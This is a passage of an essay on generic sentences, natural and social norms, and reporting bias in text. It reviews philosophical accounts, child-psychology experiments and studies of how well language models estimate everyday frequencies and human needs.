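Other philosophers start from what is normal for a kind. Pelletier and Asher (1997) proposed that a generic is true if each member of the kind has the property in the circumstances that are most normal for that member. Male ducks don't lay eggs in any circumstances, so Pelletier and Asher suggested that "ducks lay eggs" is only about female ducks. Leslie (2007) objected that "ducks lay eggs and are female" should then be true, and it isn't.

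Bernhard Nickel's version avoids this by allowing several ways of being normal. For him, "Ks are F" is true if, for at least one way of being a normal K, all Ks that are normal in that way are F. So "elephants live in Africa" and "elephants live in Asia" can both be true, since an elephant may be normal in either place. Similarly, "ducks lay eggs" is true because laying eggs is one normal way for a duck to reproduce. Roughly, Nickel counts a feature as normal for a kind if the right sort of explanation accounts for members having it. For animals, this is often an evolutionary explanation. It isn't obvious that this rules out "ducks are female", because biology also explains why there are female ducks.

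Nickel comes closer than Cohen or Tessler and Goodman to the right reason for the mayfly generic. There is an evolutionary explanation for why mayflies have a short adult life spent mostly on breeding, however few of them reach adulthood, but there is no such explanation for the poisoned trout. Thompson would object that we learn what is normal from natural history, not the other way round. Nickel can answer that his explanations come from biology, so his argument isn't circular. But then he faces the problem of the chimpanzees, because the evolutionary explanation for killing infants would make it a normal way for males to behave.

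Leslie thinks that the source of generics is in the mind. Her view is that they express the most basic way people generalise, which children use before they can handle "all" or "most". This would also explain why languages have no word for Gen, since a default needs no marker. She describes the conditions for a true generic roughly as follows:

- If the property belongs to a dimension on which people expect kinds of that sort to differ, such as how an animal reproduces or what it eats, then it is enough that some members have it.
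- If the property is striking or dangerous, it is enough that some members have it and the others are disposed to.
- Otherwise nearly all members must have it.

The exceptions must also be "negative", meaning that they lack the property without having an equally memorable one instead. A drake simply doesn't lay eggs, but a Canadian who isn't right-handed is usually left-handed, and a book that isn't a paperback is usually a hardback. This distinction explains the Canadian example better than Cohen's subgroups do, but it needs more work, because a white raven also looks like a positive exception.

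By these conditions, "the mayfly breeds before dying" is true because reproduction is one of the expected dimensions, some mayflies breed, and the rest simply die without breeding. Leslie is right to consider reproduction, but her reason is that human minds expect animals to differ in it, whereas Thompson's is that mayflies would stop existing if none of them bred. Critics also object that a theory based on which generics people accept may fail to separate what the sentences mean from the shortcuts people use to judge them.

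### A property of the kind itself

David Liebesman rejects Gen. In "dinosaurs are extinct", the speaker says something about the kind, because no single dinosaur can be extinct. Liebesman thinks that "tigers have stripes" likewise attributes a property, being striped, to the kind. This explains why nobody pronounces Gen. It also makes sense of "mosquitoes are widespread and irritating", which combines a property that only a kind can have with one we would expect individual mosquitoes to have.

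Kirkpatrick argues against Liebesman's view that "books" in a generic sentence names a single thing, as "John" does. Neither half of "books are paperbacks or books are not paperbacks" is true as a generic, so the whole sentence isn't true either. But "John is not happy" means the same as "it is not the case that John is happy", so one half of "John is happy or John is not happy" has to be true. If "books" also named a single thing, one half of the sentence about books would have to be true too.

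Gen avoids this problem by giving "not" two possible positions:

¬Gen[x](book(x); paperback(x))

Gen[x](book(x); ¬paperback(x))

The formula with "not" in front means that it is not the case that books are in general paperbacks, which is true. The one with "not" inside means that books are in general something other than paperbacks, which is false. Kirkpatrick admits that this distinction isn't enough, because some definitions of Gen bring the problem back. If Gen meant "more than half", for example, one of the sentence's two parts would be true unless exactly half of all books were paperbacks.

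Linguists find that some phrases name kinds more readily than others. "The Coke bottle has a narrow neck" can be about Coke bottles in general, while "the green bottle has a narrow neck" can only be about one bottle. A defender of Liebesman could therefore say that "books" doesn't name a kind in these cases. But books and lions are surely kinds if anything is, and "lions are male or lions are not male" is no better than the sentence about paperbacks.

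A better reply is that kinds can have gaps. Kinds get properties like being striped from their members, and perhaps the book kind gets neither the property of being a paperback nor the property of not being one. Kirkpatrick objects that this commits Liebesman to saying that the kind has neither property but does have the property of being one or the other, which sounds like a contradiction. Kirkpatrick also objects that nobody has explained how kinds get properties from their members. Liebesman himself writes that "no fully general account of inheritance will be forthcoming".

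The gaps would be less strange in a natural history. The human life form doesn't settle whether people have brown eyes, so a natural history of humans would include neither "humans have brown eyes" nor "humans don't have brown eyes", though it would include their having eyes of some colour. Thompson also joins a kind directly to a predicate without a quantifier, but he insists that they are joined differently from the subject and predicate in "John is happy". He can therefore accept the gaps without saying that kinds are strange objects. He still needs to explain how "not" works in such judgments.

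The mayfly example isn't a problem for Liebesman's theory, because the kind can breed before dying even if few of its members do. But the theory doesn't explain why the kind gets this property from the few that breed, rather than getting the property of dying young from the many that don't.

### What the word "need" adds

All of these accounts can make "humans need companionship" true, though what they require differs a good deal.

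| Account | What makes the sentence true | What a learner needs besides frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A human is more likely than not to need companionship, or likelier to than other animals | The relevant alternatives and subgroups |
| Uncertain threshold | The share of humans who need it is above a threshold the listener doesn't know | Expectations drawn from other kinds |
| Normality | In at least one normal way of being human, everyone needs it | Explanations that show what is normal |
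| Cognitive default | Some humans need it, if social life is one of the expected dimensions; otherwise nearly all do | The dimensions people expect for each sort of kind |
| Kind predication | The human kind has the property of needing it | The way properties pass between a kind and its members |

On some of these accounts, the sentence can be true even if the hermit doesn't need companionship. If it means that a human is more likely than not to need companionship, he may be in the minority that doesn't. On Nickel's account, there may be a second, solitary way of being a normal human, and the hermit may be a good example of it. If the sentence means only that some humans need companionship, we can't infer anything about him. On the kind predication view, a need of the human kind isn't automatically a need of the hermit's, just as "Pandas need a larger gene pool" is true of the kind although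 no individual panda needs one.

Tessler and Goodman's listener can reach a conclusion about the hermit, but only if she already knows something about needs. Suppose she thinks that no members need company in seven out of ten kinds of animal, and that all members do in the other three. When she hears that humans need companionship, the two possibilities get weights of 0.7 × 0 and 0.3 × 1, so she concludes that every human needs it, including the hermit. This conclusion depends on her prior, which assumes that either all members of a kind need company or none do. That is close to assuming that the need depends on the life form.

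These theories are meant to explain what makes a sentence generic, not what it is for one human being to need something. A learner can't settle that by counting, and would still have to know how the hermit's life goes without company.

### Are generics a mixed bag?

Real text gives some support to Thompson's suspicion. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues collected generics from web pages and recent Reddit comments, including "yellow potatoes have white flowers" and "swimmers have long torsos". The two have the same grammar, but the potato sentence could come from a field guide, while the swimmer sentence is presumably true because people with long torsos tend to win races. A swimmer with a short torso may be slow, but she is not defective as a human being. About a fifth of the generics in the collection were closer in meaning to "some" than to "most" or "all", according to a measure based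 on a language model's probabilities.

Generic sentences can be true for different reasons, but that doesn't prove they differ in meaning. "Most swimmers have long torsos" and "most yellow potatoes have white flowers" are also true for different reasons, and nobody thinks that "most" is ambiguous. Rachel Sterken takes a middle position. As Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues summarise it, Gen stands for different generalisations in different contexts, as "that" picks out different things depending on what a speaker is pointing at. Other philosophers think the differences are more fundamental, and that the search for one theory makes it harder to see how generics spread stereotypes. On either view, a learner would have to work out what sort of generalisation a writer is making each time.

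Thompson needs a difference in what the sentences allow a reader to infer, and his rule for combining two statements about a kind provides one. With some generics, the rule fails or changes its meaning. "Elephants live in Africa and in Asia" is true, but no wild elephant lives in both. Guerrini (2024), in *Revisiting kind predication*, notes that the sentence sounds wrong in the singular, as "an elephant lives in Africa and in Asia". The plural can mean that some elephants live in Africa and others in Asia, while the singular means that one elephant lives in both. "A bobcat breeds in spring and hunts at dusk" sounds fine, because one bobcat can do both.

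### Why a madrigal is polyphonic but not popular

The singular differs from the plural in another way that may help a learner. Compare these sentences about madrigals, a kind of song for several voices:

- Madrigals are polyphonic.
- A madrigal is polyphonic.
- Madrigals are popular.
- A madrigal is popular.

The last one sounds false or odd even when madrigals are popular. Having several voices is part of what it is to be a madrigal, while popularity is something that happened to them. Linguists call the two sorts of generalisation law-like and accidental. The bare plural can express both, but the singular with "a" can express only the law-like sort. (Psychologists have studied a similar contrast as that between principled and statistical connections.)

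Guerrini explains this by proposing that the plural sentence can have two structures. In the law-like structure, "madrigals" combines with Gen. In the accidental one, it refers to the group of all actual madrigals, and the predicate applies to each member, as "American" does in "the students are American". "A madrigal" doesn't refer to such a group, so it can only have the structure with Gen. If this is right, generics are a mixture after all, because the same plural sentence can have two meanings.

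A corpus therefore contains some trace of the difference between what holds of a kind in a lawlike way and what merely happens to be true of its members. A learner could check whether a predicate that often follows a bare plural also appears in general statements with "a". The evidence would be messy, because most phrases like "a madrigal" in ordinary text introduce a particular one, as in "a madrigal was playing", and the learner would have to set those aside. Even so, "human beings own phones" sounds normal, while "a human being owns a phone" sounds like a mistake about human beings. The clue is less useful in sentences with "need", since "a person needs friends" and "a person needs a phone" both sound fine.

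The indefinite singular also doesn't separate natural norms from social ones. "A bishop moves diagonally" is law-like, but the law is a rule of chess. "A gentleman opens doors for ladies" states a rule of etiquette. "A boy doesn't cry" sounds even more like a rule than "boys don't cry", which someone could take for a false report about how boys behave.

Italian shows the same thing through the mood of the verb. Guerrini gives a sentence that means "candidates who show up far in advance don't get hired". With "show up" in the indicative, the sentence can describe either a company rule against nervous people or a coincidence, but in the subjunctive it can only describe the rule. So a generalization can count as law-like in the grammar even when it is a rule that an employer made up and could drop.

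Dates and places might be better clues that a generic sentence states a social norm. People write that "in the 1950s, a gentleman wore a hat", or that "in Japan, a guest takes off her shoes", because they know that these customs vary. It would be strange to write "In Japan, a human being needs sleep", because people need sleep everywhere. A learner could use such limits to recognise some social norms, but only those that writers know to be local. For example, admirers of foot-binding who thought that all girls needed small feet would have had no reason to add "in China" or "these days".

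## How a generic can carry a norm

A father tells his son that boys don't cry. A doctor tells a patient that humans have two kidneys and that his scan shows one. Both speakers hold their listener to a standard without using the word "should" or "need", but the two standards have little in common.

The kidney sentence states a natural norm. The patient is missing a kidney, even though he may well live as long as anybody else, and no change of custom could make one kidney the full number for a human being. "Boys don't cry" conveys a social expectation. Nothing is wrong with the boy who cries, and his tear glands work, but he has gone against what the people around him expect of boys. If they stopped expecting boys not to cry, he would no longer be violating a norm.

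Other generics state the ideal of a role. Knobe (2024), in *In What Sense are Generics Normative?*, imagines somebody who sees a teacher insulting a student and says, "A teacher tries to help her students." People invented teaching, as they invented rules about tears, but they couldn't drop this ideal as easily as those rules. If a school's staff stopped trying to help anyone learn, most people would say they had stopped teaching.

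A generic can also report a plain regularity that people treat as a rule. People give roses on Valentine's Day, and a man who brings something else may feel that he has got it wrong, though tulips would soon seem right if everyone switched to them. Tworek and Cimpian, who use the roses as an example, think that people move from "is" to "ought" partly because they explain a custom by a quality of the thing itself, such as the beauty of roses. If beauty is the reason for the custom, giving roses seems like a good thing to do. The results of their five studies, with 629 children and adults, were consistent with this account.

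### Three-legged cows and square plates

People accept both "dogs have four legs" and "dogs wear collars", but they treat the two facts differently. *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) reports six experiments on such differences. The connection between dogs and having four legs is principled, because people think that dogs have four legs by virtue of being dogs. Many dogs also wear collars, but for some other reason, so that connection is only statistical.

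A principled connection between a kind, such as dogs, and a property has three signs. People expect dogs in general to have the property, accept "because it is a dog" as an explanation when a dog has it, and think a dog ought to have it.

Ratings collected by Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan in *Failures and successes to learn a core conceptual distinction from the statistics* illustrate the second sign. They asked 84 adults in the United States to rate generics from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9 and fell only to 2.6 when the sentence began "because they are airplanes". "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6. Across all 208 generics, the contrast between the two sorts of property remained after the researchers allowed for prevalence.

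The third sign matters most for natural norms. In *The development of principled connections and kind representations*, Haward, Wagner and colleagues (2018) tested it on 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults. A participant might see a picture of a cow with four legs, say whether most cows have four legs, and then see a cow with three. The experimenter then asked, "Is there something wrong with it?" Other participants saw a round plate and then a square one. Participants found something wrong in 68 per cent of trials when the missing property was principled, like a cow's four legs, and in 8 per cent when it was statistical, like a plate's round shape. The four- and five-year-olds distinguished the two types of property as sharply as the adults did.

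Nearly everyone had agreed that "most" members had the property in both sets, but "most" is a coarse measure. The researchers therefore asked another 45 adults to estimate percentages, and the principled properties were judged more common, at 91 per cent against 70. When the researchers kept only three properties of each sort, with average estimates of 84 and 80 per cent, the gap in the verdicts hardly changed (67 per cent against 9). The three principled properties were flying for birds, greenness for cucumbers and sharpness for knives. The other three included yellow for school buses and red for fire engines. Six items is a small set, but Prasada and Dillingham's experiments with adults had also controlled for prevalence.

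These answers follow Thompson's two rules closely. Participants judged both the square plate and the three-legged cow unusual, but thought something was wrong only with the cow. The match also holds for properties that most members of a kind lack. Prasada and other colleagues argued in 2013 that ducks have a principled connection to laying eggs. Haward and colleagues explain that nothing is wrong with a drake or a duckling that lays no eggs, but something is wrong with a young adult female that lays none. Thompson's rule for combining statements about a kind needed the same distinctions of sex and stage of life.

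People's explanations distinguished principled from statistical properties less clearly. In a second experiment with 155 people, the researchers asked questions such as why two watches told time or why two plates were round. Adults answered by naming the kind ("because they're watches") in 81 per cent of trials with principled properties, but also in 61 per cent with statistical properties. For children, the figures were 54 and 39 per cent. Haward and colleagues suggest that an answer like "because they're school buses" sometimes only tells the questioner which kind of thing to think about.

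Suppose someone reads that an unfamiliar animal, a blick, has fur because it is a blick. She could reasonably infer that a blick without fur has something wrong with it. From "almost all blicks have fur", she could infer only that a furless blick is unusual. Explanations like the first might therefore teach norms through text. But people also say that a school bus is yellow "because it's a school bus", so a reader could infer a norm that the writer did not intend.

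### From "they do" to "they should"

Children sometimes disapprove of people who differ from their group, even in harmless ways. Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016), in *So it is, so it shall be*, told children aged four to thirteen, and some adults, about two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, that differed in harmless ways, such as the toys they played with. Participants then judged individuals who did or didn't conform, such as a Hibble who played with the Glerks' toys. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, the children thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk. This tendency weakened with age, and the adults did not share it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, a review of research on norms, adds that children gave reasons such as "that's not allowed", although they had heard only what was common in the group. *Children's descriptive-to-prescriptive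 tendency replicates (and varies) cross-culturally* reports the same tendency in mainland China, with some variation.

Haward and colleagues think that the Hibble and the cow probably fall under different norms. Their best evidence is that adults stop blaming the Hibble but still find something wrong with the cow. The complaints also differ, since a three-legged cow hasn't done anything forbidden.

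Young children may separate natural and social norms less clearly. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports studies in which 747 participants, children aged four to nine and adults, judged invented animals and social groups. The children said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike the rest of its kind, although animals presumably don't know of any such rule. Perhaps children begin with one idea of how members of a kind should be, apply it to both animals and social groups, and only later learn which departures are defects, which are offences and which are neither. If so, people learn at least part of the difference between natural and social norms, and text may contain some of the evidence they learn from, such as how adults respond to a child who has called a Hibble naughty.

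Adults don't learn it perfectly, however. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey in 30 European countries about questionable acts such as paying cash to avoid tax. People tended to find an act more justifiable the more common they thought it was. This is only a correlation, and people may do more of what they think they can justify, but the review also cites experimental evidence. Adults like these wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

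### Does "boy" have a second meaning?

Philosophers disagree about where the norm in "boys don't cry" comes from. One proposal starts from nouns such as "scientist" and "friend", which seem to have two standards for who counts. In 2013 Knobe, Prasada and the psychologist George Newman described such concepts as having a dual character. A woman who runs experiments all day but doesn't care whether her results are true is a scientist in the sense that it is her job, but in another sense she isn't one, because she lacks the values that the work should serve. "Second cousin" has no such value-based standard, since a man who never writes to his relatives is as much a second cousin as anyone else.

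Leslie applied the idea to gender in 2015. On her view, "boy" and "man" have a second, normative meaning, so "boys don't cry" means roughly that boys who live up to the ideal of boyhood don't cry. Her most striking evidence is the remark that Hillary Clinton was the only man in the Obama administration. The speaker means that she alone had the toughness he expects of men. The remark isn't a generic, so the ideal seems to come from the word "man" rather than from a generalisation.

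Samia Hesni argued in 2021 against giving normative generics a separate meaning in this way. Her case is strongest for nouns that have no ideal attached. A parent may say "Forks go on the left" to teach a child how to lay the table, but a fork on the right is no less a fork. When a nursery teacher says "we don't bite" to a child who has just bitten somebody, "we" has its ordinary sense. People often correct others by describing what people do. If this habit explains "Forks go on the left", it may also explain "Boys don't cry", and the Clinton remark could be a figure of speech, like calling a brave man a lion. The habit also makes sense of a mother who answers, "Boys do cry." She is using a fact to dispute the father's norm, whereas on Leslie's view she might seem to have changed the subject.

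But speakers can't turn just any description into a norm. Knobe imagines someone outraged to find a teacher listening to Coldplay, because she believes that teachers should have better taste. She can't express this belief by saying "a teacher has good taste in music". On Leslie's view, this is because good taste in music isn't part of the ideal of a teacher. Someone on Hesni's side could answer that the singular with "a" expresses only law-like generalisations, as with the madrigal, and that nothing about being a teacher calls for good taste in music. Both answers assume a link between teaching and helping that doesn't exist between teaching and musical taste. Knobe says that helping follows from the "characteristic ideals" of being a teacher, but admits that he doesn't know what such ideals are.

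He does show that they differ from what is best overall. Suppose an Experiment Discussion Club gives up experiments to campaign for human rights. The change may make it a better club, but not a better Experiment Discussion Club.

The dispute affects how to read sentences about people in general, because "human being" may have a dual character too. People call a kind official "a real human being" and torturers "inhuman" without doubting that they all belong to the species. So "human beings look after their old" could describe natural history or express an ideal, as "a scientist follows the evidence" does. Foot would say that the ideal comes from the natural history. A model couldn't infer this from the sentence, because people would write the same sentence if she were wrong.

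### Is a principled connection a natural norm?

There is a good argument for treating principled connections as natural norms. People reason about the three-legged cow just as Thompson says they should. They infer the defect from the kind without relying on a percentage, and even four-year-olds, who know very little biology, do this. If humans can recognise what belongs to a life form, they would probably give answers like these in an experiment.

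But they give the same answers about watches, which have no life form. Haward and colleagues hold that principled connections occur in every domain, including geometry, where there is one between being a triangle and having three sides. A watch that doesn't tell time is defective because people make watches to tell time. In *Teleological generics*, Korman and Khemlani (2020) relate principled connections to such purposes. They point out that "cars are for driving" sounds true and "cars are for parking" sounds false, although people park cars as often as they drive them. A car's purpose belongs to the people who make and use it, whereas Foot meant the role a feature plays in the organism's own life.

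Even for living things, a connection that passes for principled can conflict with the natural norm. One example is the connection between cucumbers and greenness, which was among the matched items in the experiment with children. Cucumbers are green in shops because growers pick them unripe. A cucumber left on the vine until its seeds are ripe usually turns yellow. A person who thinks that something is wrong with a yellow cucumber may be right as a cook, but the green cucumber is the one whose development was interrupted.

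Anscombe's example of human teeth raises a similar doubt. The usual thirty-two include four wisdom teeth, which some people never grow. By Thompson's simple rule, someone without them is defective in that respect. But she chews perfectly well with twenty-eight teeth, and she may avoid an operation to remove wisdom teeth. Foot's test gives a better result, but only if we know whether wisdom teeth still have a role.

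A property can also be useful without having a principled connection to the kind. Yellow paint makes a school bus easier for other drivers to notice, but people rarely see anything wrong with a school bus of another colour. Iodised salt protects many people from iodine deficiency, yet nobody would say that someone eats it because they are human.

Whether lacking a property counts as a defect sometimes depends on how the property is described. Haward and colleagues included scratching furniture among the statistical properties of cats, and a cat that leaves the sofa alone is no worse for it. But cats scratch things, furniture included, to look after their claws and mark their territory, and a cat that never scratched anything might well have something wrong with it. Human needs often appear in text as the particular things people do to meet them. People write that they rang their mothers or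 went to the pub, and a learner that classed each of these as a mere habit might miss the need for company behind them.

Needs also cause trouble for the explanation test. "He needs friends because he is a human being" sounds fine, but "He has friends because he is a human being" sounds wrong, since he has them because he met people and got along with them. If an experimenter tests the property of having friends, the results may therefore classify friendship as statistical even though people think of it as a human need. Putting "need" into the sentence fixes this, but then the good suit becomes a problem again, because many people would accept "he needs a good suit because he is a man".

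The question "is there something wrong with it?" is also limited because it covers only defects in an individual. When nobody talked or signed with Ana, the problem was her situation. People who fully understood what she needed could still answer "no" if an experimenter asked whether something was wrong with her.

Stereotypes are the most worrying case, because the connections they assert can feel as principled as the one between cows and their legs. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review experiments in which people learned about invented groups. In one, the psychologists Noyes and Keil told adults about the Vawns, either in generics or in sentences about a single Vawn. Adults given generics were much more willing to treat Vawns as a real kind. One statement used to measure this was that, for some of a Vawn's properties, it makes sense to say, "This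 person has that property because it is a Vawn." Prasada and Dillingham took nearly the same kind of explanation as a sign of a principled connection.

The generics had only a small effect on whether people thought Vawns shared an inner nature. People drew that conclusion mainly when the generic was about something biological, as in "men grow beards", and not when it was about customs or beliefs. Adults therefore don't treat every property of a group as part of its members' biology. This distinction is easy to apply to beards and pork, but harder to apply to friendship, which is neither a bodily feature nor obviously just a custom.

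Social causes can make real stereotypes as regular as natural features. Neufeld and colleagues discuss "girls play with dolls", which someone might explain by an inborn wish to care for others, or by toy shops putting dolls in the girls' section. On the second explanation, a girl still plays with dolls because she is a girl, in that shops and relatives treat her as one. The generalisation isn't a coincidence, and it would hold for another girl born into the same society. But it depends on how the society is arranged, and a girl who prefers trains has no defect.

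*Conceptual Form* (Prasada, 2026) compares the structure of everyday concepts to "mental lenses" through which people think and talk about things. Prasada doesn't claim that this way of thinking belongs to the things themselves. Thompson and Lewens could both accept that people have such lenses, though Thompson could add that some of what people see through them is really there. The experiments can't settle whether it is, because people would find something wrong with three-legged cows on either view. A principled connection does show that people take some standard to go with the kind. That standard may be the organism's own, or it may come from a cook, a toy shop or a father who disapproves of crying.

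### A model that agreed with people

Hu and colleagues also compared language models with their human raters. A model whose judgements matched people's on every principled connection would have learnt something that no table of frequencies contains. It would treat wings and passengers differently even if nearly every aeroplane had both, and it would classify the cow as defective but not the plate. Making these distinctions is a large part of telling needs from non-needs and reasoning from them.

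Haward and colleagues used common properties, so agreement about them would not show whether the model could cope with a change in prevalence, such as a city where half the people sleep four hours a night. To find out, an experimenter would have to describe a population in which most members lack a principled property, and see whether the model still judged that something was wrong with them.

Scoring a model by its agreement with people can also reward it for repeating their mistakes. A model that said cucumbers turn yellow when ripe would lose marks if it were scored against shoppers who think ripe cucumbers are green, and a model that refused to explain a child's taste in toys by her sex might lose marks too. Human ratings are also a doubtful standard because people's idea of what is normal mixes the average with the ideal. The ratings are good evidence of how people think about kinds,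 but testing whether a model has found a natural norm also requires evidence from botany or medicine.

A more useful question for such a model is who is worse off when the property is missing, and why. The yellow cucumber disappoints a cook, and a school bus in dull paint puts its passengers at risk. An adult without friends is usually worse off himself, even if nobody else minds.

That question alone doesn't settle every case, because breaking a social norm can hurt too. A boy who cries at school may have a miserable year. The model would have to infer that his misery comes from the other children's mockery and would end if they stopped. For a boy whom nobody talks to, it would have to infer that he would still be missing something even if everyone around him thought his silence was normal.

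## What text records about human needs

A learner limited to text can find out what happens to people without friends only if someone has written about them. But people write about a small and unrepresentative part of human life, and they rarely mention most of what keeps them alive.

### More murder than breathing

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compared how often things happen with how often they appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" only 23,997. Writers mentioned somebody's eyes about 18 million times and somebody's spleen about 47,000 times, although nearly everybody has both.

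Gordon and Van Durme named this gap reporting bias and gave two reasons for it. First, people leave out what everybody already knows, because cooperative speakers, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed, say as much as their listeners need and no more. Second, people write about what interests them. They usually mention that a man has one leg, but rarely that he has two. Common things do appear in text when people care about them. Writers mention brown hair more often than red hair (594,997 times against 382,989), but they still mention red hair far more often than its rarity would suggest.

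Listeners partly correct for this habit. Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, gave people in the United States short conversations about everyday events. In one, a speaker says her friend Anahita thanked her boss and adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" After additions like this, participants tended to rate the ordinary behavior as less usual for that person than when it went unmentioned, presumably because nobody would announce it otherwise. When the speaker just said "She meant it", they tended to rate it as more usual than when it went unmentioned.

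Gordon and Van Durme's crash figures illustrate how large the bias can be. In the United States in 2006, there were 83 plane crashes (counting any event that damaged the plane), about 101,000 motorcycle crashes and 4.3 million car crashes. The web text contained about 604,000 mentions of plane crashes, 269,000 of motorcycle crashes and 1.7 million of car crashes, or roughly 7,300 mentions for each plane crash, fewer than three for each motorcycle crash and 0.4 for each car crash. The text also covered other years and countries, so these ratios are mainly useful for comparing the three types of crash.

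### Early neural models

The programs that Gordon and Van Durme had in mind extracted claims from text and counted them. A neural language model, by contrast, can give a high probability to a sentence that never appeared in its corpus. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether this ability was enough to overcome the bias in three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

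Researchers estimated how often an American does or undergoes each of twenty things in a lifetime, from some 660 million breaths to a 1 in 229 chance of being murdered. They then measured how strongly each model favoured the matching verbs in phrases such as "The person is". The models did pick up some facts that people rarely state, but overall they were further from the real frequencies than counts from web text were. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the counts were 2.94 away, RoBERTa was 3.08 away, and BERT and GPT-2 were both 3.77 away. RoBERTa scored being murdered almost ten times as high as breathing, compared with about eight and a half times in the counts. BERT scored it only two and a half times as high, so not every model exaggerated murder more than web text does.

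Colours showed the same problem. In the Wikipedia sentences that Shwartz and Choi collected, the colour word that most often appeared with "banana" was green, because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that language models' colour judgments matched this kind of biased text more closely than what people see.

### Has scale helped?

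A larger corpus contains more sentences about breathing but also more about murder, and the proportions change only if the added text comes from people who write differently. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly argues that a model trained to predict text will match the frequency of events only if the text reports events in proportion to how often they happen, which it usually doesn't.

The most direct test of scale comes from models that learn from captioned images. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked at four things that people tend to leave out of captions: where objects are relative to each other, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after. They estimated that only 0.1 per cent of the roughly two billion captions in the LAION collection described a spatial relation. They then tested 32 versions of the OpenCLIP model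 that differed in size and amount of training. More computation didn't improve spatial or temporal judgments, and it helped only slightly with negation. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation. In one model, adding translated captions from other languages lowered scores on every skill except negation, where the model still did worse than chance.

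Asking people for the missing information worked much better. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators ordinary instructions for captioning 100 photographs, two captions contained a real negation and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. The researchers also trained an existing model further on data with many counting examples, which raised its counting score from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. The same amount of ordinary data raised it only to 50.7 per cent.

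Some commercial models did far better than OpenCLIP, and a few were almost perfect on spatial relations. Their developers hadn't published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this came from scale and how much from data chosen to fill the gaps. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples also did not weaken another distortion, a model's associations between gender and occupation.

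These results apply only partly to text without pictures. A caption writer can rely on the picture to show that the cat is on the left, but a novelist has to say so if it matters.

In newer work on text, Chi and colleagues asked people and models how likely various everyday events were, such as someone meaning it when they thank their boss, or crying while they do. They tested 28 combinations of model and method and measured agreement with people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, scored above 0.4 on both the typical and the unusual events (0.43 and 0.51), and only when it reasoned before answering. Most of the other models also changed many of their answers when the same question came with names and a short conversation.

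Models did better when they only had to rank events by likelihood. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written most of the pairs of events, with human corrections. In about 80 per cent of the new pairs, people's average ratings agreed about which event was more likely. So models may be fairly good at identifying the more common of two events without being able to estimate how common either is.

Larger models seem to have learned more of what people leave unsaid, especially when they can reason, but size alone doesn't reliably make up for what text omits. Repeating Shwartz and Choi's comparison of murder and breathing on current models would test this more directly. Even a perfect score would show only that a model had learned what people usually do, not what they need.

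### Four claims about humans

Consider how need, behaviour and mention combine in four claims. The table gives rough descriptions, not measured rates.

| Claim | Is it a need? | What people do | What people write |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need dietary fibre | Yes, for healthy digestion and to lower the risk of several diseases | Most adults in countries such as Britain and the United States eat less than health authorities advise | They often state it |
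| People need to shift position when they sit or sleep | Yes, because constant pressure damages skin | Nearly everybody who can move does it | They rarely state it outside medicine and nursing |
| People need to check their phones often | No | Many people do it all day | They often describe the habit but seldom call it a human need |
| People need eight glasses of water a day | They need water, but there is little support for this amount as a rule for everybody | It varies a lot | They often state it |

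A learner that inferred human needs from how people behave would be wrong about fibre and phones, and it would be right about shifting position only because nearly everybody does it.

A learner that went by what people write would do no better. It would probably accept that people need fibre, but it would also accept that they need eight glasses of water, and it might never come across the claim about shifting position. The claim about water is awkward because it is close to a truth. A model can learn that people need water without learning what is wrong with "people need eight glasses". The amount they need depends on their size, the weather and how active they are, and food and other drinks supply part of it.

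The word "need" also covers different things in the first two rows. A person can eat little fibre for years and feel well, and the harm shows up partly as a higher risk of disease later. Somebody who can't move at all may develop a pressure sore within hours. Writers are likely to record the harm from immobility more clearly, because they can see what caused it.

### Why the number of statements isn't enough

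A simple model shows why counting can't separate the true claims from the false ones. Suppose that the number of times people state a claim is

statements = occasions to speak × chance of speaking on each occasion

An occasion is any situation in which somebody might make the claim, such as a visit to the doctor or an article about diet. The numbers below are invented.

| Claim | Occasions | Chance of speaking | Statements |
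|---|---|---|---|
| People need fibre | 500,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 |
| People need eight glasses of water a day | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| People need to shift position | 10,000,000 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| People need to check their phones often | 50,000 | 0.002 | 100 |

The first two claims each have 10,000 statements and the last two each have 100, but each pair contains one real need and one false claim. There are fewer occasions to mention the eight glasses than fibre, but people repeat the rule more readily because it is short and easy to remember. People could mention shifting position whenever anyone sits or lies down, but almost nobody thinks it worth saying.

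Truth doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. It can affect the count only by changing the number of occasions or the chance of speaking, and so can many other things, including fashion and advertising. Bayes' rule makes the same point. A learner should update the odds that a claim states a need as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(this count | need) / P(this count | not a need)

If a need and a popular error are equally likely to produce 10,000 statements, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the count doesn't change the odds that the statements describe a need. Knowing how many people eat enough fibre or drink eight glasses of water a day wouldn't help either if those shares were equal.

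If people are generally less willing to repeat false claims, finding a claim many times in text is some evidence that it is true. Gordon and Van Durme describe an earlier evaluation in which judges rated 480 claims that a program had extracted from text. Claims the program had found at least twice got better ratings than claims it had found once, but further repetition made little difference.

### People who go without

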